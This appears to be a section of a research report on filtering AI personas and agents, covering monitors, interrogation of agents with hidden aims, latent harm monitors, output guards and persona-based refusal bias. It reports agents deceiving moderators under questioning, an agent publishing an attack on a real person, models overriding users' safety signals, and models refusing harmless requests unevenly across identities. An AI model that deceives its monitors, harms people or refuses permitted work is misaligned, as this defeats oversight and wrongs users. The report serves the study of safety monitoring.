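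### Reviewing the set-up and questioning the agent

A reviewer that sees only a description lacks information about the model's tools and users. In an early test, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024) gave the reviewer the whole configuration. The researchers built seven malicious chatbots with OpenAI's service for custom versions of ChatGPT. Several were coding assistants that supplied unsafe code, and another posed as a counsellor while passing on what users told it. The researchers then gave ordinary ChatGPT each bot's instructions, reference files and connections to other services, and asked it to look for malicious code, deception and privacy breaches. ChatGPT identified the attack every time.

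Antebi and colleagues reported no test on harmless chatbots, so a reviewer that flagged every chatbot as harmful would have got the same score. The bots they tested had also been given harmful jobs, so their configurations contained something close to a request, while Rex's configuration does not. The test is nearly three years old.

The idea is still sound, because a configuration shows much more than a character does. Rathbun's would have included the blog and the lack of any review before posting. A reviewer could have used those facts to judge how easily an angry article would reach the public, which SOUL.md did not show. A modern test would need harmless configurations, including some with unpleasant characters, and harmful ones that contain only a disposition.

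A filter can also ask the agent what it is doing. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Bot-Mod, a moderator for social networks of AI agents. It first uses the agent's post to assign a probability to each of five possible aims: ordinary participation, hidden advertising, pushing a political message, extracting information from other agents, and spam. It then asks up to three questions, which cover how the agent produced the post and checkable details. One question states a confident guess about the agent's aim for the agent to correct.

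Bot-Mod doesn't judge whether an answer sounds innocent. It calculates how probable the answer would be from a model with each aim, and updates its estimate:

new P(aim) is proportional to old P(aim) × exp(β × e)

Here e is how much better than usual the aim explains the answer, and β sets how much weight an answer gets. In a simplified case with two possible aims, suppose the post suggests a 20% chance that the agent is secretly advertising. If the agent then gives three answers, each twice as probable from an advertiser as from an ordinary participant, the odds of advertising rise from 1:4 to 2:1. That is a probability of 67%, and Bot-Mod flags the agent because the probability is over half.

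On a composite score for detecting bad aims and naming them correctly, Bot-Mod reached 0.736, compared with 0.610 when it used the post alone. In communities it had not been calibrated on, the scores were 0.684 and 0.604. It wrongly flagged 9% of harmless agents in familiar communities and 7% in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers told malicious agents to act innocent under questioning, Bot-Mod's detection rate in familiar communities rose from 67% to 71%, while that of a language model judging the same kind of answers fell from 64% to 53%.

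Bot-Mod looks for hidden aims, and its malicious agents had instructions to hide theirs, but Rex has no hidden aim to find. Rathbun's agent could have truthfully answered that it wanted to fix bugs in scientific software, which would have been consistent with ordinary participation. A hypothetical question, such as what it would do if a maintainer rejected its code, would reveal more about its disposition. But an agent may not predict its own conduct well, so rejecting some of its code in a test and observing its response would be more reliable.

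### Reading the model's internal state

A monitor could also read the activations of the model playing the role. In principle, this would show how the model has interpreted the role and the request together, before it writes anything. It would also take little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 such monitors on 15 open models. They used 2,248 misleadingly worded prompts, in which harmful requests looked respectable and harmless ones sounded alarming. They compared each monitor with the model's own refusals, setting the monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

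The results depended on where the monitor read the activations. Monitors that read them at the end of the user's request, trained on the same 2,000 examples of each kind, caught between 24% and 36% of the harmful prompts. None clearly beat refusal, and classifiers that used only the text did about as well. One monitor that read the activations just before the model's reply caught 44%, but the researchers suspected that it was detecting the model's decision to refuse.

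To check, they took pairs of models and looked at prompts that one had refused and the other had answered. Let a be the probability that model A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one it answered, and let b be the same probability for model B. They calculated

Π = a + b − 1

If the two monitors gave every prompt the same score, Π would be zero, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered. A positive value means each monitor follows its own model's decisions. For one monitor design, Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Of the 38 monitors, every one that clearly beat refusal also followed its model's decisions. Part of the apparent gain came from replies that the researchers' word-matching rule had counted as answers. A check of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help.

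This is a problem for monitoring personas, because if a role makes a model more willing to write threats, a monitor that copies the model's decision will become more permissive too. The study ran every model without a system prompt, so it didn't test this directly. The monitors that read the end of the request depend less on the model's decision, but they would have to detect Rex's danger from much the same information as a text guard.

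Combining monitors doesn't solve the problem either. Of the 344 requests that Gemma 4 answered only in softer wording, Karne's best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. Seven monitors together, held to the same 1% false-positive rate, missed 184. Many of the monitors missed the same requests, and each extra monitor used up part of the 1% allowed for false positives.

### Testing the configured model

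The most direct way to estimate h(r, s) is to run the model with its role, as auditing agents do with newly trained models. A tester would write requests Rex is likely to get, send each to the model with and without the role, grade the responses, and weight the results by how common each kind of request is.

One attempt per request isn't enough, because models don't give the same answer every time. Karne sampled eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if any of them complied. If a model responds harmfully 10% of the time, one attempt has a 10% chance of revealing this, and eight attempts have a 57% chance. For the formula, though, the tester should record the share of responses that were harmful, because counting every request with at least one harmful response would greatly overstate how often Rex responds harmfully.

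The choice of requests matters even more. If the tester drew 100 requests at random from Rex's traffic, about four would produce harmful responses, compared with one for the model without the role. In roughly one such test in ten, Rex would produce at most one harmful response and look normal. If all 100 requests were arrears letters, the tester would expect 30 harmful responses with the role and one without it. Thinking first about whom a debt collector writes to would therefore save a lot of testing. A filter that reads role text could help by suggesting which situations to test, even when it can't determine whether the role is harmful.

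This test is the only repair described here that measures the quantity in the formula, and it accounts for the particular model that plays the role. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the right situation to test. A tester who checked Rathbun's agent on bug fixes would have learned only how it handled bug fixes. The test also goes out of date when the operator changes the model or when an agent edits its own file.

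### Screening outputs and ignoring the role

One objection to predicting behaviour is that a service could ignore the role text and check what the model writes and does. The description of Rex does no harm by itself, and Mrs Lee is harmed only if a threatening letter reaches her. The check would work the same way whether the character came from a system prompt, training or steering. It would also not affect novelists and game designers unless their characters threatened a real person.

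This argument is strong, and mostly right for single pieces of text. A threat in a letter is much easier to recognise than the potential for one in a character sketch. The same is true of the insults that value-based personas produced in response to political topics, and of dangerous instructions from a model whose personality has weakened its refusals.

Uber uses a version of this approach for its customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* checks both the user's request and the agent's reply against lists of what the agent is for and what it must not do. Compared with a general guard based on a language model, it raised accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9% and lowered the rate of false approvals (letting through something it should have blocked) from 25.0% to 4.7%. Part of the improvement came from detecting more off-topic questions (93.5%, up from 57.3%), many of which were harmless.

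But this system does take the role into account, because Uber builds the list of permitted tasks partly from the agent's own system prompt and then treats it as correct. Rex's job is to write to people in arrears, so a request for such a letter would pass. The check on the reply could still stop a threat if the list of forbidden behaviour covered it.

Timing is a bigger problem, because *Persona Guardrail* checks the agent's final reply and not the steps before it. If an agent sends a letter partway through its work, the letter is gone before the check runs. A service could hold every outgoing message and post until a guard approved it. That might have stopped the article about Shambaugh, if the guard had classified 1,100 words of indignant criticism as an attack on a private person. But the agent's earlier searches for information about him would have looked like ordinary research.

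Some harm never appears in a single output. The malicious agents in Al-Lawati and colleagues' study wrote posts that looked harmless, and the best method that read only the content scored about 0.60, well below Bot-Mod. Antebi and colleagues had ChatGPT review both the configurations and the transcripts of their malicious chatbots. It identified most of the attacks from the transcripts but missed the theft of information, part of which took place through a connection to another service. Similarly, a debt collector could offer easy terms to some people and refuse them to others while writing only polite letters.

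Even a good output filter lets through more harm when a role makes the model produce more. Suppose the filter catches 80% of harmful responses. Out of 1,000 requests, the model without a role produces 10 harmful responses and the filter misses two. With Rex, the model produces 39 and the filter misses about eight.

A service could therefore use the role to decide which responses to check most closely. If tests showed that Rex's harmful responses were concentrated in arrears letters, the service could have a person read those 100 letters before they went out and leave the other 900 responses to the output filter. A careful reader would find 30 of the 39 harmful responses, and the service would not have to ban Rex.

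## What happens when filters flag personas too readily

Suppose a service screens a million role specifications, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter flags 800 (80%) of the harmful ones. If the filter also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless specifications, it raises 49,950 false alarms, and only about 1.6% of its flags are correct. If it flags only 1% of them, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and about 7.4% of its flags are correct.

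The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (p × r) ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of specifications that are harmful, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless specification in 1,250.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured p, the share of specifications that are harmful, and the result depends heavily on it. If one specification in ten were harmful, 64% of the flags would be correct even at a false-positive rate of 5%.

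That 5% is realistic for difficult text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard with a false-positive rate of 4.00% on the harmless questions in XSTest and 9.05% on another benchmark, WildJailbreak. Both benchmarks consist of prompts, so the rate for character sketches could be higher or lower.

### Why harmless and harmful personas look alike

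Stories and games include many immoral characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled 54,591 portrayals of fictional characters and had a language model grade the characters' morality. Villains made up 2.6% and egoists, who are selfish and manipulative without being malicious, another 27.5%. A million specifications for fictional characters with the same mix would include 26,000 villains and 275,000 egoists, far more than the 1,000 harmful specifications in the example.

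One of the villains is Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king from *Game of Thrones*. His profile describes a cruel ruler who wants power and adoration and lacks empathy. Someone who wanted a model to torment a real person could write much the same profile. The two requests differ in who receives the output, which a character description seldom includes.

Training and research need unpleasant or troubled characters too. A company might want a simulated abusive customer for new staff to practise with. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses a model to infer hateful personas from posts on the forum 4chan, then uses those personas to generate hate speech for analysis.

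In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated users talk to Replika, a companion app. The users included people with depression or eating disorders and a man from the misogynistic incel community, and 15.2% of Replika's replies to the nine users were harmful. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models for simulating the users and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it could stay in role without safety interruptions. A filter that blocked these personas would have prevented a study of how to protect people like them.

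### How well models play villains

Models can be too cautious with bad characters even when no filter is involved. Yi and colleagues tested leading models on 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a profile and a scene, with an instruction to act the part. Language models then listed the ways in which each performance departed from the profile and rated how serious each lapse was, from 1 to 5. The score was

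S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer scene. A character with two lapses rated 4 over ten turns would score 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 2.1.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
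| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models already struggled with ordinary selfishness. They also tended to replace cunning with open aggression. For a scene in which two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. If caution caused this, it made the villains less convincing but no gentler.

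Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without such training, and some of their figures fit the explanation poorly. For example, loyal paragons drew larger penalties (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Villains may also just be harder to write.

The scoring is another weakness. The raters were language models, which may have trouble judging villains for the same reasons other models have trouble playing them. A single fidelity score also can't be used to tell whether a model is holding back or writing badly. The models date from 2025, and the study measured their behaviour, not the performance of any filter.

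### A villain with a safeword

A good role specification can separate menace in a story from harm to the person playing. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, wrote one for Lord Malachar the Undying, the antagonist of a dark fantasy game. It has four rules:

- Malachar stays threatening and rejects all offers of friendship.
- He never acknowledges that he is in a game.
- He de-escalates immediately if the player gives a real-world safety signal. The safeword "lantern" is one, and so are a request to stop, a statement that the player is under 18, and signs of real distress.
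- His violence is implied rather than graphic, and his hatreds don't mirror real-world ones.

A player whose character begs for mercy should therefore get contempt, while a player who types "lantern" should get a pause.

Models often failed to follow these rules. Ghate and colleagues tested each model in 240 conversations, with another model playing users who pressured it. Qwen3-32B overrode the player's safety signals 58% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B did so 62% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake, breaking character 73% of the time. The method was designed to return to situations that had already caused failures, so ordinary players would probably see fewer failures.

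The specification may be partly to blame, because its opening and closing instructions to stay in character at all times conflict with the instruction to de-escalate. A line giving safety signals priority over everything else might help, but the study didn't test one.

The safeguards in Malachar's specification mention hatred and threats in order to forbid them, so a filter that reacts to alarming words might rate the specification as riskier than a version without the safeguards. A filter that understood the safeguards would probably pass it. That would be fair to the author's purpose, but it would poorly predict how Qwen behaves when a player asks to stop.

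### Refusals that depend on who someone is

A role specification can include a person's age, sex, religion or politics, so a filter that screens it could treat some groups worse than others. The early evidence for this comes from how chatbots treated users who described themselves.

For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The model refused conservative political requests from liberal users 76% of the time and from conservative users 44% of the time. It refused liberal political requests from conservative users 68% of the time and from liberal users 40% of the time. When users asked for restricted information, it refused women more often than men and younger people more often than older ones. It also refused Asian-American users more often than other ethnic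 groups on every type of request.

The model treated fans of football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives, and it refused requests from Los Angeles Chargers fans at consistently high rates.

These results are historical, because much newer models have replaced GPT-3.5. They were also imprecise. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some users and answered for others. This made differences easier to find, but it means the refusal rates don't describe everyday use. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates on requests for restricted information.

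Newer tests still find differences, though not in every model:

- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 prompts that models completed for some stated identities and refused for others. On these prompts, refusal rates differed sharply between users who said they were Black and users who said they were white, with Black users refused more.
- *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) assigned the identity to the model instead of the user. Models wrongly refused 14.68% of harmless tasks with such a persona, much more than without one. For a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.
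- *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion as 627 different women. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once for 8.1% of the white personas and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". No other model refused at all.
- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for advice and found no difference in access between identities, although the tone of the advice varied. It used only 30 career prompts per group.

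All four measured model behaviour, but tests of classifiers bear more directly on filtering. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) reported fairness problems in moderation services from OpenAI, Google and others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) helps explain where such differences come from. In that study, a model called GLM wrongly classed 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group.

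Much of that gap came from the test itself. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed and use among themselves. A novelist who truthfully writes a character who uses these slurs could run into the same problem. Differences in how much real hate speech the classifiers missed mostly remained after the correction.

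None of these studies tested a guard model on role specifications that differed only in the character's identity. Researchers could easily do this by taking a few hundred harmless specifications, changing only the character's group in each, and comparing false-positive rates across groups. They should include personas defined by their values, because a filter that flags devout characters more often may be penalising their opinions, as in the dispute over which values count as harmful.

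### Being stricter and being better

Lowering a filter's threshold after it misses a harmful persona makes the filter stricter, but no better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures strictness and accuracy separately.

Let H be the share of harmful texts that a filter flags and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

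d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the filter separates harmful texts from harmless ones. A filter that guesses at random has a d′ of zero. Response bias, c, measures how readily the filter flags texts, and a lower c means a stricter filter.

The next table applies this to the million specifications. The first row is the filter from the opening example.

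| Filter | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | d′ | c | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 1.6% |
| Stricter | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 0.5% |
| More lenient | 56% | 1% | 2.49 | 1.08 | 5.3% |
| Better | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 | 7.4% |

An operator can move between the first three rows by changing the threshold, but reaching the last row requires a filter that uses more information or interprets it better.

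Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to find out what a system prompt changes. They counted a refusal as a flag. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt, including ones that emphasised refusing harmful requests, answering directly, or asking for clarification. Each kind came in three versions: vague, explicit, and explicit with a rule for doubtful cases.

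Clearer prompts made the models stricter. The average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the added rule, while discriminability barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average scores would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with vague prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% with the added rule.

The kind of prompt also affected strictness (response bias) more than discriminability. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The kind of prompt scored 0.286 for response bias and 0.080 for discriminability. The choice of model had by far the largest effect on discriminability, at 0.914.

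The study has weaknesses. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the responses, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105 final labels. Because of cost, the three most advanced models received just 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others. The prompts set safety priorities instead of assigning personas, and the results concern refusals, not filters.

Still, they are a warning for anyone who plans to fix a guard by rewriting its policy. A developer could give gpt-oss-safeguard a longer, stricter policy on dangerous characters, see it catch more of them, and conclude that it had improved. The developer would also have to test it on harmless villains to see whether d′ had risen or c had merely fallen.

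### Hostile characters in public catalogues

Companion and role-play platforms have to decide what to do with large numbers of villainous characters. On Character.AI, anyone can create a character and publish it for others to talk to. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected data on about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Several of the ten most popular were openly hostile. Alice the Bully, who greets users by bumping into them and calling them a dweeb, had 259 million chats. Sukuna, who orders users to bow down, had 333 million.

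A filter often has little text to check. Only a third of the characters had a long description and 4% had a detailed definition, so the greeting may be the fullest account of the character. Alice's greeting is rude, but it doesn't show how she would treat a lonely teenager an hour into a conversation.

People have ordinary reasons for wanting such characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes a type it calls the "Dark Soul", a morally complex character for angsty, emotional stories. One example is a grumpy neighbour.

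Platforms mostly manage this material with labels, age limits and rules about real people, and leave fictional hostility alone:

- JanitorAI has a policy, last edited in June 2026, on content warnings and a "Dead Dove" tag, a fan-fiction term for disturbing material. JanitorAI also strictly forbids harassing or discriminatory content directed at a real person, and it bans graphic violent comments in reviews, even about fictional characters.
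- AI Dungeon, a text-based adventure game, sorts stories into age ratings comparable to those for films and video games. A story about friendly vampires is suitable for pre-teens, while descriptions of deadly violence belong in a higher category.
- Character.AI has a minimum age of 13, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator. Lee and Joseph report that in November 2025 the company banned minors from open-ended chat.

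These measures do little to help adults avoid hostile characters. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) studied 16 platforms and found that most let users filter characters by gender and adult content. But characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about it.

Wei and colleagues put 5,000 harmful questions to 100 popular characters, and again to 100 random ones, on each of 16 platforms. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Because these characters are popular, companies have a commercial reason not to remove them.

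The choice of platform seems to matter more than the choice of character. The share of unsafe answers ranged from about 39% on the safest platform to 80% on the least safe. Differences between types of character were smaller. Child characters, for example, were about ten percentage points safer than their platform's average. Removing the worst characters would therefore leave much of the problem.

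Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify less safe characters by features such as occupation and personality. Its F1 score of 0.81 doesn't by itself justify automatic removal, because F1 depends on how common unsafe characters are in the test. A classifier that catches 81% of unsafe characters and wrongly flags 19% of safe ones scores 0.81 when half the characters are unsafe. If 1,000 of a million specifications were harmful, only about 0.4% of that classifier's flags would be correct.

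Wei and colleagues suggest using predictions to warn users and help creators rather than to remove every unsafe character, since a world of only inoffensive ones "would lack depth". When a prediction is wrong, a warning does much less damage than a ban.

A platform could also test a character's behaviour when the filter flags its specification. In the opening example, the filter flags 50,750 specifications. Suppose a behavioural test then catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly fails 5% of the rest, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. The test would flag 640 harmful specifications and about 2,500 harmless ones, so about 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. People could review about 3,100 cases far more easily than 50,000, but the two stages together would miss 360 of the 1,000 harmful specifications.

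Even a careful review before publication can't determine how a character will affect each user. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of role-play companions and followed 102 others for two weeks. They concluded that risk depends on the character's personality, the user's existing depression, loneliness or anxiety, and how the two interact. Among the more vulnerable users, it was harder to predict when risky content would appear and how long it would last. They therefore recommend safeguards that respond to changes during a conversation. Such safeguards could leave Alice the Bully in the catalogue and still intervene when a user is no longer playing.
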